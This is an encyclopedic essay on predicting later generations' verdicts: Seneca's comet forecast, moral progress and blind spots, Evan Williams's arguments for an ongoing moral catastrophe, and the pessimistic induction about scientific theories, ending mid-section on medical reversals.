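# Foreseeing the judgement of later generations, and judging the errors of the past

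## The expectation that later people will find us ignorant

The expectation that later generations will find the present one ignorant, or wicked, goes back at least to the Roman philosopher Seneca, who died in 65 CE. People who share it usually reason that their ancestors believed things that now look absurd and did things that now look cruel, so it would be odd if their own generation had stopped making such mistakes. Some philosophers ask what supports this prediction, and whether anyone could work out in advance which present beliefs and practices later people will condemn. Others ask whether the later judges would be right, and how far people today may criticise the dead for errors that are obvious only in retrospect.

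Seneca wrote that later people would find his generation ignorant in the seventh book of his *Natural Questions*, which is about comets. The full treatise also covers the weather, rivers and earthquakes, and John Clarke translated it as *Physical science in the time of Nero* (1910). Classicists date the seventh book to between 60 and 64 CE, according to the Dickinson College Commentaries' *Seneca's Life and Writings*, because Seneca mentions a comet of 60 but not the one of 64. Educated Romans could follow the five planets they knew and had recently learned why the moon goes dark in an eclipse, but they could not agree on what a comet was or where it went.

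Most Stoics held that comets were fires that formed in dense air and moved across the sky following their fuel. Seneca, though a Stoic himself, disagreed, arguing that whatever the air produces dies quickly, yet a comet in Nero's reign had stayed in view for six months. He also argued that a fire feeding on thick air should sink, since air is thickest near the ground, but comets never came down. The two comets that had appeared in his own time had moved in steady curves, as planets do. He concluded that comets were permanent bodies with their own orbits, seldom visible from earth.

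Seneca admitted that he could not tell whether other comets moved like the two he had described. He predicted that someone would one day show where comets travel, why they keep so far from the other stars, how large they are and what they are made of. He wrote that the day would come when "posterity will be amazed that we remained ignorant" of such plain things.

That day was about sixteen centuries away. Comets are lumps of ice and dust on long, eccentric orbits, and the most famous, Halley's, returns every 75 or 76 years. Seneca was right that an explanation would come, and roughly right about the orbits, but he stated two mistaken beliefs in the same tone. He thought the body of a comet was dense, solid fire. He also believed that a comet cast suspicion over the whole year in which it appeared, and he offered as proof the storms and earthquakes that had accompanied a recent one.

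Later readers have disagreed about how much credit Seneca deserves. The historian Edward Gibbon, in a note to the *Decline and Fall*, his history of the Roman Empire, admired the "philosophic mind" of the seventh book but warned against confusing a vague prediction with a real discovery. William Whewell, a nineteenth-century historian of science, thought Seneca had reached his opinion more from enthusiasm than from any solid reason. Whewell took the opinion as a sign of how people come to believe in universal laws once they start to care about speculative knowledge, rather than as a lucky guess.

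Whewell seems a little hard on Seneca, who did give reasons. Romans had only recently learned the cause of lunar eclipses, and many nations still did not know it, so Seneca thought knowledge could be expected to go on growing. He also argued that comets appear so rarely, and return at such long intervals, that many generations would have to observe them before anyone could explain them. This accounts fairly well for his contemporaries' ignorance and how it could be remedied. But it gives no hint of what the explanation would be, and on that point Gibbon's warning still holds.

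Seneca did not expect later generations to be morally better. The historian J. B. Bury, in *The Idea of Progress* (1920), called his remarks on future discoveries unique in ancient literature, but noted that they fall far short of a belief that humanity improves. Seneca thought that fire and flood periodically destroy human life, and that each new age begins in innocence and declines into luxury and vice. Straight after the passage on posterity, he complains that vice is still making progress. He thought knowledge could decline too, since the schools of philosophy were dying out for lack of pupils and his contemporaries were losing much of what earlier generations had found. He expected more discoveries if people kept looking, but he was not confident that they would.

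### Progress, blind spots and later verdicts

Seneca distinguished two things that we tend to merge when we use the word "progress". *Intellectual progress* is growth in true, well-supported beliefs and in the means of finding them. Philosophers of science disagree about what this growth consists in, and Finnur Dellsén compares four answers: theories get closer to the truth, theories solve problems more effectively, knowledge accumulates, or understanding increases, so that people can explain correctly and predict reliably. The study of comets has progressed on all four accounts. Astronomers today have truer beliefs about comets than Seneca had, and more knowledge of them. They can answer his questions about the size and composition of comets and predict when Halley's will return.

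*Moral progress* is change for the better in moral belief or practice. Frauke Albersmeier, in *The Concept of Moral Progress* (2022), observes that writers most often cite the abolition of chattel slavery in Britain and the United States as an example, and often forget abolition anywhere else. Writers still disagree about the concept, even though they agree on the example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002) reports a common view that science has clear standards for recognising an advance and morality does not.

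In *Moral progress* (2021), Hanno Sauer, Charlie Blunden and colleagues divide philosophers by whether they hold a broad or a narrow conception of moral progress. The broad conception counts any morally desirable change, while a narrow one excludes some of these changes. If a tyrant dies of cancer, for example, many lives improve, but nobody has reasoned or behaved better. Suppose that planters free their slaves only because slavery is no longer profitable. On the broad conception, this is moral progress without qualification. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, who defend a narrow conception, would ask whether anyone's moral capacities had played a part.

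Beliefs and practices can also change at different rates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* gives the treatment of animals as an example: many people in Western societies now find factory farming hard to justify, but most still eat what it produces.

A *blind spot* is a serious error that most members of a society do not recognise as an error. The Romans' ignorance about the paths of comets was not quite a blind spot, because Seneca and his readers knew that they did not know. Their confidence that comets foretold disasters comes closer, at least where something important depended on it. Slavery is the standard moral example. Most white people in eighteenth-century South Carolina did not think slavery unjust. The people they enslaved were in a better position to know, so when philosophers speak of a society's blind spot, they often mean a blind spot of those who make its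 rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of her work, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that unaccountable power produces what she calls moral blindness, that cognitive biases sustain it, and that a better argument is seldom enough to cure it.

Many wrongs persist even though people recognise them. Anthony Appiah, another philosopher in the same survey, argues that many people believed the slave trade was immoral long before Britain abolished it, and that a sense of collective shame and honour finally moved them to act. If he is right, the British of those last decades knew the trade was wrong but lacked the will to stop it, which calls for a different remedy than ignorance does.

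A *later verdict* is the judgement that people of a later time pass on the beliefs or practices of an earlier one. Modern astronomers pass one on Seneca's solid fire, and modern people generally pass one on slaveholders. A later verdict need not be correct, so a society that went back to slavery and laughed at the abolitionists would be passing one too.

### Five claims in one

Gerald Jones, in *Moral Blind Spots*, an article for the magazine *Philosophy Now*, puts the popular expectation in a few lines. People find the past wanting, so their descendants will find them wanting. Present social and moral practices have flaws that nobody can quite see, and people who know this can seek the flaws out. Jones has moved here from a forecast about opinion to a statement that real flaws exist, and from there to the hope of finding them. Talk of this kind usually runs together at least five claims:

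1. People today hold serious errors.
2. Later people will notice those errors.
3. People today can tell which of their beliefs and practices the errors are.
4. The later judges will be right in what they condemn.
5. The later judges may fairly blame people today.

Each of these can be true while the next is false. A port town might keep slaves and believe that comets are burning air, and be wrong about both. If a neighbouring power that also kept slaves then conquered the town and burned its books, no one would ever notice those errors.

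Suppose instead that the town survives and the townspeople's great-grandchildren free the slaves and chart the comets. The descendants discover the errors, but that does not mean the townspeople could have identified them beforehand. Seneca was sure that later generations would correct him, but he could not have guessed that they would correct him about the fire.

Suppose next that the townspeople do find their errors. A few of them work out that slavery is unjust and persuade the rest, and a traveller with good records corrects their beliefs about comets. Their descendants rightly condemn the slaveholding, but they make a mistake of their own by also condemning the moneylending. Many societies have thought lending at interest a sin, and Sauer and colleagues list it among the things that people once moralised by mistake.

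Finally, even if the descendants are right about everything, they may be wrong to blame the town for its theory of comets, since its people had no way of knowing better. Seneca took this view of his own predecessors. He called the old theories of earthquakes crude and inexact, but asked his readers to "listen indulgently to the ancients", because everything was new to those who made the first attempt and later discoveries owed something to them.

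It is much harder to say whether the same indulgence should extend to moral errors. Thomas Nagel, one of the realists discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks the reasons against slavery were open to anyone who could see that pain is bad and that what gives one person a reason gives others the same reason. But he thinks people under feudalism could not have reached the case for freedom of religion, because it depends on ideas about the individual and the state that had not yet developed. If so, later judges could be right that a medieval town wronged its heretics and still have little ground for blaming it, while slaveholders would have a weaker excuse. This distinction is open to dispute, and those who object to presentism, the habit of interpreting or evaluating the past by the standards of the present, would be wary of the conclusion about slaveholders.

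The five claims also need different evidence. A long record of past mistakes bears directly on whether people are seriously mistaken now, and Sauer and colleagues cite the philosopher Evan Williams as one of those who have argued from past errors to present ones. The record is much weaker evidence about whether anyone can identify the present errors, and by itself it is no evidence about who deserves blame.

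Whether later judges can be right about something like slavery depends on what makes a moral verdict correct. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever any person or society believes, so they see abolition as progress because people came to recognize something that was already true. Relativists hold that moral claims are true only relative to some standpoint, usually that of a society. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* describes a version in which "slavery is unjust" is true from the standpoint of most Norwegians today and false from that of most white South Carolinians in the eighteenth century, and nobody can prove either standpoint superior.

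That looks like change without progress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* gives the relativist reply that Americans before the Civil War already had arguments against slavery, and that they progressed by accepting what their own values implied. On this view, a later verdict could correct people today wherever it drew on values they already hold. It is not obvious that every supposed case of moral progress fits that pattern.

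## Why a society should expect to hold serious moral errors

People who expect later generations to condemn them usually assume they judge no better than their ancestors did. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill defended that assumption in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), where he wrote that "ages are no more infallible than individuals". Every age has held opinions that later ages thought absurd, and Mill was certain that later ages would reject many opinions common in his day.

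Mill thought that few people take precautions against their own fallibility, though nearly everyone admits to it. People who doubt their own judgement rely on what "the world" thinks, by which they mean their own party, church or class. It does not trouble them that people in other groups think the opposite, or that they trust their own group only by accident of birth. Mill remarked that the same causes that made a man an Anglican in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking.

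Later ages can also reject a true opinion, so Mill's prediction does not by itself show that his contemporaries were mistaken. His examples are more useful for showing how sincere people go wrong. He believed that the judges who sentenced Socrates to death for impiety honestly thought him guilty, and that the high priest who condemned Jesus was probably as sincere as the respectable people of Victorian England. His last example is Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher. Mill thought him wiser and kinder than almost anyone else of his time, yet by Mill's account he authorised the persecution of Christians out of a sense of duty. If a man like that could go so wrong with a clear conscience, other people's sincerity is poor evidence that they are right.

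Arguing against censorship, Mill expected the objection that the chance of error should not stop governments from banning a doctrine they think harmful. After all, governments have levied bad taxes and fought unjust wars, and nobody concludes that they should never tax or fight. Mill answered that we may presume an opinion true because everyone has had the chance to refute it and nobody has, but not in order to stop anyone from trying. On his view, people may act on fallible opinions as long as they leave those opinions open to attack, because people correct their mistakes through discussion and experience.

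### The argument from other societies

Evan Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that liberal Western societies, and the United States in particular, are probably committing some enormous wrong without knowing it. He calls a wrong a *moral catastrophe* if it meets three conditions. It must be serious, closer to death or slavery than to insult or inconvenience. It must be large in scale, so a single wrongful execution does not qualify. And many members of the society must share responsibility for it, as Americans who owned no slaves did when they bought what slaves produced.

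His first argument, which he calls the Inductive Worry, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People can commit grave wrongs while sincerely following their own moral views and those of their society.
2. Most other societies have done so.
3. Our society is in much the same position to judge its own conduct as those societies were.
4. So our society is probably committing grave wrongs too.

To support the first premise, Williams asks the reader to imagine a Nazi who sincerely believed that he was improving the human condition. His sincerity might reduce the punishment he deserved, but Williams thinks his life would still have been a moral disaster. Some philosophers disagree because they hold that morality never condemns people for missing an obligation they could not have discovered, so a moral catastrophe cannot be innocent. But they can still grant that the victims suffered and that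 the society ought to have stopped, which is most of what worries Williams.

To support the second premise, he challenges readers to name one society other than their own that did not oppress people for their race, sex, religion or birth, launch unnecessary wars and sanction torture, and he doubts that there is one. He says that he is no historian and that his belief in the wrongdoers' sincerity is largely an impression. He finds it hard to believe that so many crusaders, inquisitors and slave-owners were pretending. If Appiah is right about the last decades of the British slave trade, some of them came close to pretending, and their cases show weak will rather than mistaken belief. But there would have to be a great many such cases for the historical record to contain no sincere moral errors.

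Nick Beckstead (2013), in a doctoral thesis on the importance of the far future, gives a shorter version of the same argument. He points to past moral errors about children, women, slaves, immigrants, prisoners, animals and almost every other group that people have marginalised. Those errors affected much of each person's moral thinking, and they leaned in one direction, so they did not average out. He infers that people today make similar errors, even where they feel very confident.

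Societies have disagreed about slavery, so they cannot all have been right about it. One could object that people today judge past societies by their own moral views. A contributor to the online discussion *Moral progress vs the simple passage of time* points out that if a society's morals changed entirely at random, its members would still see progress when they looked back, because recent generations would tend to hold views closer to theirs than remote generations would. So the impression that everyone used to be wrong, and has gradually become less so, proves very little. But this does little to defend present views, because if moral opinion does change at random, there is no reason to think it has just reached the truth.

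### Are we any better placed than the Romans?

The third premise is the most open to attack. Williams defends it with the example of the Romans, who thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but still owned slaves and crucified people. Abolishing human sacrifice was progress, but the Romans could not see how much more they had left to make, and Williams thinks we cannot see how much we have left to make either.

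People today know far more facts than the Romans did. Beckstead accepts that this should reduce moral error, but he doubts that it comes close to eliminating it. He cites research by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt which suggests that people usually reach moral judgements through unconscious emotion and find reasons afterwards, so when someone disproves one reason they can find another. People also have to absorb a fact before it can correct them. Americans typically believe that about 20% of the federal budget goes on foreign aid and would like it to be about 10%, but the true figure is under 1%.

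In *Moral Knowledge and the Genealogy of Error*, Nicholas Smyth is even more sceptical about blaming past wrongs on factual mistakes. Medieval Christians, for example, seem to have been hostile to Islam because they resented its military and cultural success, and they were largely right about that success. Smyth argues that anyone who claims to know a moral truth their ancestors missed must explain the ancestors' error in a way that does not apply equally to themselves. Philosophers have blamed class interest, selfishness and religion. But Smyth notes that, on one account, modern egalitarian beliefs have similar origins: liberal egalitarianism grew out of the lower and middle classes' fear of authoritarian terror, and the belief in human equality descends from the belief that all souls are equal before God.

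This leaves open the possibility that egalitarians are right, since interest and religion can lead people to true beliefs as well as false ones. But Smyth undermines the comfortable explanation that our ancestors were biased and we are not. He admits that he has not examined every possible explanation, and Mill suggests a better one, that people today are freer to criticise their society. A Roman slave could not vote or publish a complaint, while the descendants of American slaves can do both. If Anderson is right that unaccountable power causes moral blindness, these freedoms should make a large difference.

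I think political freedom helps protect a society from serious moral errors, but mainly from errors that harm people who can speak up. Animals cannot complain about how people treat them, and people who are not yet born cannot vote. Foreigners can complain, but seldom to anyone who needs their support. Mill did not think his own comparatively free country was safe from error either. In 1857 a court in Cornwall sentenced a man to twenty-one months in prison for offensive remarks about Christianity, some of which he had written on a gate. Mill thought social stigma silenced unpopular opinions even more effectively than the courts did.

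Societies have also corrected many of their worst moral errors. *Moral Catastrophes and Progress* (2020), a post on the blog 200-Proof Liberals, calls this both good and bad news, since people seem to be improving and so have probably not finished improving. The philosopher Michael Huemer, in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues that values have become more liberal over human history because liberalism is objectively correct. If so, people today probably hold fewer moral errors than the Romans did, but they could still hold several terrible ones.

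Correcting moral errors is reassuring only if societies are finding fewer of them over time. A proofreader who finds forty mistakes on the first reading of a manuscript and thirty-eight on the second should expect to find more. Williams expects the first generation to get everything right to have parents who got nearly everything right. His own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted, so his generation is probably not the first. New practices such as factory farming also create chances for moral error that earlier societies did not have.

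### The many ways of going wrong

Williams's second argument, the Disjunctive Worry, does not rely on history. He asks readers to imagine that society is now exactly as they think best. It could still be wrong about who matters morally, what harms people, how to punish, how much the rich owe the poor, or what the living owe to future generations. In each case he means an error that victimises about a million people a year, or does something comparably bad. A million a year is roughly the rate at which the Nazis killed Jews during the Holocaust.

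A society can be wrong about many moral questions in more than one way. If a fetus has the same right to life as an adult, the United States has tolerated about a million murders a year for decades. If pigs matter in proportion to their consciousness, and are a hundredth as conscious as people, killing a hundred million of them a year is as bad as killing a million people. If neither fetuses nor pigs matter, about a million American women a year carry accidental pregnancies to term because their culture has wrongly taught them that they have a duty to, and this may greatly disrupt their plans.

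Williams then supposes that someone is 95% confident, on each of fifteen independent issues, that society is not making a catastrophic mistake. Issues are independent if being wrong about one doesn't change the chance of being wrong about another. The chance of being right about all fifteen is then 0.95^15, or about 46%. So there is about a 54% chance of at least one catastrophic mistake, even though this person is fairly sure about each issue.

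The figure depends heavily on how the errors are related:

| How the fifteen possible errors are related | Chance of no catastrophic error | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 46% | 54% |
| Mutually exclusive, so at most one can be real | 25% | 75% |
| All real or all unreal together | 95% | 5% |
| Five independent groups of three that stand or fall together | 77% | 23% |
| Seven pairs of opposite errors, and one single error | 45% | 55% |

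If the errors exclude one another, their chances add up, and fifteen times 5% is 75%. If they always occur together, there is in effect only one issue, and the chance of error stays at 5%. Williams says his 46% is conservative partly because many possible errors are mutually exclusive, such as punishing criminals too harshly and too leniently. But errors usually exclude only their own opposites, which hardly changes the result, as the last row shows. Opposite errors matter more because they add to the number of possible errors.

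Errors with a shared cause are a bigger problem for Williams, and Beckstead thinks that past errors did follow a pattern. A society that overlooks anyone who cannot protest may be wrong about animals, future people and the foreign poor all at once. A shared cause lowers the chance that something is badly wrong, but the expected number of catastrophes is still fifteen times 5%, or 0.75, in every row of the table. A society with any catastrophe would therefore have more of them on average. A common bias would also be a reason to doubt the 95% confidence.

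The 95% figure is an assumption. At 99% confidence on each issue, the chance of getting all fifteen right is 86%, and it takes sixty-nine independent issues to make at least one error more likely than not. Williams thinks a full list would be much longer than fifteen and that the chance of error on some items is far higher than 5%.

Long lists also tend to distort people's estimates. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, reported that people judge a hypothesis more probable when someone breaks it into parts. For instance, people tend to think death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" is likelier than death from "natural causes". A commenter on *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, a LessWrong forum post that borrows Williams's title, objected that people who list many possible evils, give each a small percentage and combine them will always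 get a large total, because they are bad at estimating small probabilities.

The objection seems right about the method, though it does not show that the total is too high. If the fifteen issues are independent, someone who puts the chance of any catastrophe at 20% must put each one at about 1.5%. If they think each deserves 5%, they must change one figure or the other. The record of past societies is useful here because it bears directly on the total, and using it doesn't require a list of issues. Someone who doubts that we resemble the Romans can still object that the record is a poor guide.

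### If there are no moral facts

Williams addresses his arguments to fellow moral realists. He concedes that someone who denies objective moral truths can dismiss all the possible catastrophes at once, and some commenters on the LessWrong post tried to. One wrote that an evil nobody perceives does not exist, but slaves did perceive the evil of slavery.

A more careful relativist can keep part of the argument, since a society can fall short of values it already holds. Smyth notes that relativists usually want room for such mistakes, partly because they do not want to say that the ancient Babylonians were right to drown adulterous women. On this view, a society today could be committing a catastrophe by its own standards. There would probably be fewer such catastrophes, since conquest and hierarchy may have been among the most basic values of some past societies. Beckstead replies that past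 people plainly did make serious moral errors, and that a theory is worse if it cannot account for those errors.

Someone unsure about realism might give it a 50% chance of being true, accept Williams's 54% chance of an ongoing catastrophe if realism is true, and think catastrophe impossible if it is false. They should then put the chance of an ongoing catastrophe at about 27%, which is high for something on the scale of slavery.

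### An error that nobody can name

The philosopher John Danaher (2019), in *Are we in the midst of an ongoing moral catastrophe?*, accepts both of Williams's arguments but disputes what Williams concludes from them. Williams recommends faster intellectual progress and a society flexible enough to reform quickly, which Danaher finds too vague to be worthwhile. He also doubts that anyone as uncertain as Williams could recommend anything. He argues that an open market in moral ideas may spread bad ones if people are biased towards them, and that a flexible society is easier for a moral revolutionary to ruin. If any course might be catastrophic, Danaher says, the uncertainty is paralysing. If instead some moral beliefs are secure, people will hold on to them and judge every reform by them, so the reforms will be more conservative than Williams expects.

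The vagueness weakens the proposed remedy but not the case for expecting serious moral errors. The objection about paralysis is close to one that Mill answered, and his answer still works fairly well. He argued that people can act on a belief that may be false if they leave others free to show that it is. The person in Williams's calculation is also 95% sure about each issue, which is plenty to act on. Danaher himself compares the case to death, where each particular cause is unlikely but dying of one of them is not.

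Danaher's argument about secure beliefs is stronger. Williams needs some secure beliefs, because he could not argue from past errors without being confident that slavery was wrong. But it is unclear that such beliefs would make reform conservative. Danaher's example is negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering matters more than increasing happiness, and anyone who applied it to a hundred million pigs a year would want drastic changes. Negative utilitarianism would, however, count against some measures that Williams is willing to consider, such as spending less on easing the suffering of the dying to pay for progress.

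Williams calls his reasoning "non-constructive" because neither of his arguments shows what the error is. Similarly, we can know that at least two people in a room of 367 share a birthday without knowing which two. Opponents of abortion, prisons or meat therefore cannot cite Williams as evidence that their own cause is the one later generations will take up. Even if someone learned for certain that at least one of the fifteen independent possible errors was real, the probability of each would rise only from 5% to about 9%, so they should still think that society was probably right about any given one of those issues.

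The real error may not be on the list. Williams gives an example that he expects few readers to have considered. Most people assume that the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerves joining the two halves of the brain, unites them in a single mind, but perhaps it instead lets a dominant mind in one half give orders to a second mind in the other. If so, the United States would have some 300 million bored and frustrated slaves, and nobody would have done anything to help them.

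## Whether present science will be overturned like past science

If each half of the brain did hold a separate mind, as in Williams's example, people would have missed it because their theory of the brain was wrong. Philosophers of science have long argued about whether such past mistakes make present ones likely. In 1978 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam named the *pessimistic induction*, the argument that because most successful past theories proved false, present ones probably will too.

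The argument threatens *scientific realism*, the view that the successful theories of mature sciences are at least approximately true. Moral realism is a separate view, and people can hold either without the other. Putnam had defended scientific realism by arguing that the success of science would be a miracle if it were false. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact, predicts the electron's magnetism to better than one part in a billion. It is hard to see how a badly wrong theory could do that.

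Laudan (1981) replied in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* that badly wrong theories have often been very successful. In the early nineteenth century the physicist Augustin Fresnel assumed that light travels as waves through an invisible medium, the aether. Siméon Poisson, a critic of the theory, worked out that it implied a bright spot at the centre of the shadow of a round disc. This seemed absurd, but an experiment confirmed it. James Clerk Maxwell, the leading physicist of the next generation, thought the aether better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in science, but physicists now think it does not exist.

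Laudan listed twelve theories of this sort, including the caloric theory, which held that heat is a fluid, and the theory that diseases come from an imbalance of bodily humours. He added that geology was a successful science between about 1920 and 1960, even though geologists believed that continents never move sideways. He guessed that for every successful past theory whose central terms still seem to name real things, there were half a dozen whose terms do not.

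Some of these cases are weaker than others. Roush (2012), in *Pessimistic Induction*, notes that humoral medicine could offer little against the plague except herbs and bloodletting, so it was much less successful than germ theory. Some philosophers also argue that the aether played no part in the calculations behind successful predictions. But physicists did not know that at the time, and scientists today may not know which parts of their own theories are unnecessary for their predictions.

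Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, sets out Laudan's reasoning in five steps:

1. Suppose that success is a reliable sign that a theory is true.
2. Then most of today's successful theories are true.
3. Then most past theories are false, because they conflict with today's.
4. But many of those past theories were successful.
5. So success is not a reliable sign of truth.

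This conclusion is weaker than the popular one. It removes a reason for believing present theories without showing that they are false, and Saatsi points out that it would hold even if they were all likely to be true. To predict that present theories will fail, a pessimist must also assume that they do not differ observably from the past theories that failed. Williams needed a similar premise about societies.

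### Theories nobody had thought of

Scientists often accept a theory because it beats its rivals, but they can only compare it with rivals that someone has thought of. The American philosopher Kyle Stanford based a second pessimistic argument on this in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). As Votsis puts it in a review of the book, scientists throughout history have failed to conceive of alternatives that the available evidence supported about as well as the theories they held.

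Stanford's examples include the theory of light. Eighteenth-century physicists thought light was a stream of particles, their successors thought it was a wave, and physicists today describe it with quantum mechanics. The first group never considered quantum mechanics, because nobody could have described it to them. Similarly, doctors blamed disease on the humours, then on bad air, then on contagion, and finally on germs. Stanford thinks that scientists have repeatedly missed better theories, and so are probably missing some today.

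Stanford's argument concerns scientists rather than theories, so it does not depend on whether the humoral theory counts as a success. But it still generalises from only eight episodes. In *Historical Inductions*, Mizrahi accuses both Laudan and Stanford of cherry-picking, and compares them to someone who denies that smoking causes cancer by pointing to a few healthy smokers. He adds that the same episodes also allow an optimistic reading, which seems fair, since in each case scientists did eventually think of the better theory.

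Stanford's cases, though, include major past theories of light, heat, disease and inheritance, which are the natural comparison for today's main theories. The cases are weaker evidence about more modest claims, such as the boiling point of a liquid or the distance to the moon.

### The number of false theories at the start

Suppose one person in a thousand has a certain disease. A test detects every case, but it also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. If a thousand people take the test, about 51 will test positive, and only one of them will be ill. So someone who tests positive has only about a 2% chance of having the disease, though the test seems good. People who overlook this because they forget to consider how common the disease is commit the *base rate fallacy*.

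This example comes from Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, who think both sides of the dispute about science make the same mistake. Lewis (2001), in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, had already accused the pessimists of it, arguing that successful false theories may outnumber successful true ones simply because true theories were once rare.

Some made-up numbers show how this could happen. In both periods below, every true theory succeeds and so does one false theory in five.

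| | Early period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| True theories, all successful | 10 | 70 |
| False theories | 90 | 30 |
| False theories that succeed | 18 | 6 |
| All successful theories | 28 | 76 |
| Share of successful theories that are false | 64% | 8% |

People in the later period would see that nearly two thirds of the early successful theories were false. If they inferred the same about their own successful theories, they would overestimate the proportion of false ones by a factor of eight. Success is exactly as good a sign of truth in both periods, but more theories are true in the later one.

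Saatsi objects that nobody can draw up such a table for real science. A historian would have to count the false theories that failed, and it is unclear whether to include every proposal in every journal or only those of eminent scientists. Magnus and Callender agree that nobody can find the real numbers, but conclude that the problem ruins the realists' argument too. Suppose that 90% of all theories succeed, and that the success rate is 95% for true theories and 5% for false ones. A successful theory then has a 99.7% chance of being true, which seems to support realism strongly. But these figures are consistent only if about 94% of theories were true to begin with.

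Some philosophers recommend asking about particular things, such as atoms, instead of whether science as a whole is trustworthy. Physicists came to believe in atoms because of evidence such as Jean Perrin's experiments of 1908, not because of an argument that most theories about atoms turn out to be true.

The philosopher Marc Lange has pointed to a different gap in the argument, which Saatsi also discusses. Suppose you join a company's ten-member board and learn that its membership has changed 240 times in ten years. This alone doesn't show that you will soon lose your seat, because all the changes may have been in a single seat, either yours or someone else's. Likewise, most discarded theories may come from a few unsettled subjects.

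Saatsi answers that a theory can be false even if no one ever replaces it, so long, stable acceptance does not prove a theory true. He is right about truth, but Lange's point is still a sound objection to the popular expectation that later generations will *overturn* what people believe now.

### Whether present science is different

Present theories are based on much more scientific work than the theories on Laudan's list were. Fahrbach uses this to reply to the pessimists in *How the growth of science ends theory change*. By his figures, which Mizrahi quotes from a 2011 paper in *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, scientists had done half of all scientific work in the previous fifteen to twenty years. All twelve theories on Laudan's list were abandoned more than a century ago, when scientists had done only about the first 5%. The growth has continued at 8% to 9% a year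 since 1980, according to *Scientists around the world report millions of new discoveries every year* (Baker and Powell, 2024), a rate that doubles the annual number of papers in under a decade.

If science always grows at such a rate, however, most scientific work is always recent. A geologist in 1950 could have said that scientists had done most of their work since 1920, and that nobody in that time had shown that continents move. Within twenty years geologists had changed their minds. A growing number of papers supports a theory only if the extra work would have exposed the theory if it were false, and papers that take the theory for granted may not do so. Still, theories that have survived a great deal of varied testing have stronger support than Fresnel's aether theory had.

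Mizrahi tried to replace the pessimists' chosen examples with random ones. He searched two scientific dictionaries and a companion to the history of science for words such as "theory" and "entity", which gave 1,046 entries, and drew 40 of them at random. Scientists accept 32 of the things those entries describe, including atoms, enzymes and photons. He classed three as abandoned, including the ether and absolute space, and five as open to debate, including superstrings and the multiverse.

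This sample is better than a list compiled to prove a point, but it has a serious flaw. Modern dictionaries mostly explain terms that scientists still use, so discarded ideas are less likely to appear in them. Mizrahi also sampled biology and physics papers published since the early 1980s, where the bias is worse, and found far more current ideas than there are discarded ones on Laudan's list. A similar sample of papers from 1850 would presumably have shown that physicists accepted the aether. His figures show that science does not consist mostly of discarded ideas, but they are little evidence of how long current ideas will last.

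In *Optimism about the Pessimistic Induction*, Sherrilyn Roush argues that past scientists' failures are largely irrelevant to whether today's scientists are right, because they have more evidence, from different experiments, and keep inventing new methods for gathering and judging it. The evidence that refuted the phlogiston theory of burning, she observes, has no bearing on quantum theory. The only relevant likeness she sees between past and present scientists is that both had good evidence, in some sense, for what they believed.

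A pessimist will reply that earlier scientists also thought their evidence was better than their predecessors'. Roush answers that this matters only if better evidence never brings anyone closer to the truth, or if nobody can tell better evidence from worse. The claim that better evidence never helps is an objection to all reasoning from experience, and it doesn't depend on the history of science.

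Her reply works better against Laudan than against Stanford. New instruments and statistical methods help scientists test the theories they have, and sometimes suggest new ones. But it is less clear that they have made scientists much better at imagining theories nobody has yet proposed.

### Claims that will last

The philosopher Peter Vickers thinks that some present science is safe from being overturned and that outsiders can tell which. In *Identifying Future-Proof Science*, and in a short paper from the same year, he says that at least 95% of the relevant scientists must be willing to call such a claim a scientific fact, and that their community must be large, international and diverse. In *What is future-proof science?*, Vickers (2022) maintains that no claim meeting this standard has ever been overturned, "despite enormous opportunity".

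He tells people not to assess the scientific evidence directly. *Second level evidence for future proof science* explains that one reason is that the evidence for a major claim is too large and specialised for any one scientist to master. Even a scientist who spent years on it would see it from one possibly biased perspective. A large and varied community is less likely to share a single bias.

The standard is sensible, but its perfect record is hard to interpret. If 300 independent claims had met it and the true failure rate were 1%, all 300 would still survive about one time in twenty. Large international communities are also fairly recent, so many qualifying claims have had little time to fail. Someone also has to decide afterwards which past communities qualified. Vickers, in *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever*, includes the fierce opposition to continental drift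 among the views that scientists have completely overturned. To maintain that the record is perfect, he must hold that the opponents fell short of 95% or were not diverse enough, and it is difficult now to find out how many of the world's geologists would have called fixed continents a fact in 1950.

Even agreement among living scientists is not easy to measure. According to the news outlet Coda Story, Vickers wanted to found an institute to survey them, but an early trial was nearly worthless because the question started a debate about whether grass really has a colour. Still, the large number of replies encouraged him to try again with a plainer question.

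### Reversals in medicine

In *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions*, the philosopher Samuel Ruhmkorff suggests that if the history of science supports any pessimism, it supports pessimism about particular fields. His example is medical research, whose reliability has recently been assessed as poor. He does not think distrust of one field should extend to science as a whole.

Such local arguments avoid several of the problems with Laudan's. Inferring from medical studies of twenty years ago to those of today involves comparing similar researchers who use similar methods, which partly meets Roush's demand. The base rate is also easier to estimate. Magnus and Callender point out that true theories in physics show no further signs of being true, but doctors can run a larger and better trial of a treatment and see whether patients do better with it. When such a trial shows that an established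 treatment is useless, or worse than what it replaced, doctors call this a *medical reversal*.

Medicine is prone to reversals because doctors often have to act before anyone knows what works. They may adopt a treatment because their beliefs about the disease suggest it should work, or because a small study looked promising. Many patients recover anyway, and their doctors may credit the treatment, as must have happened quite often with bloodletting.

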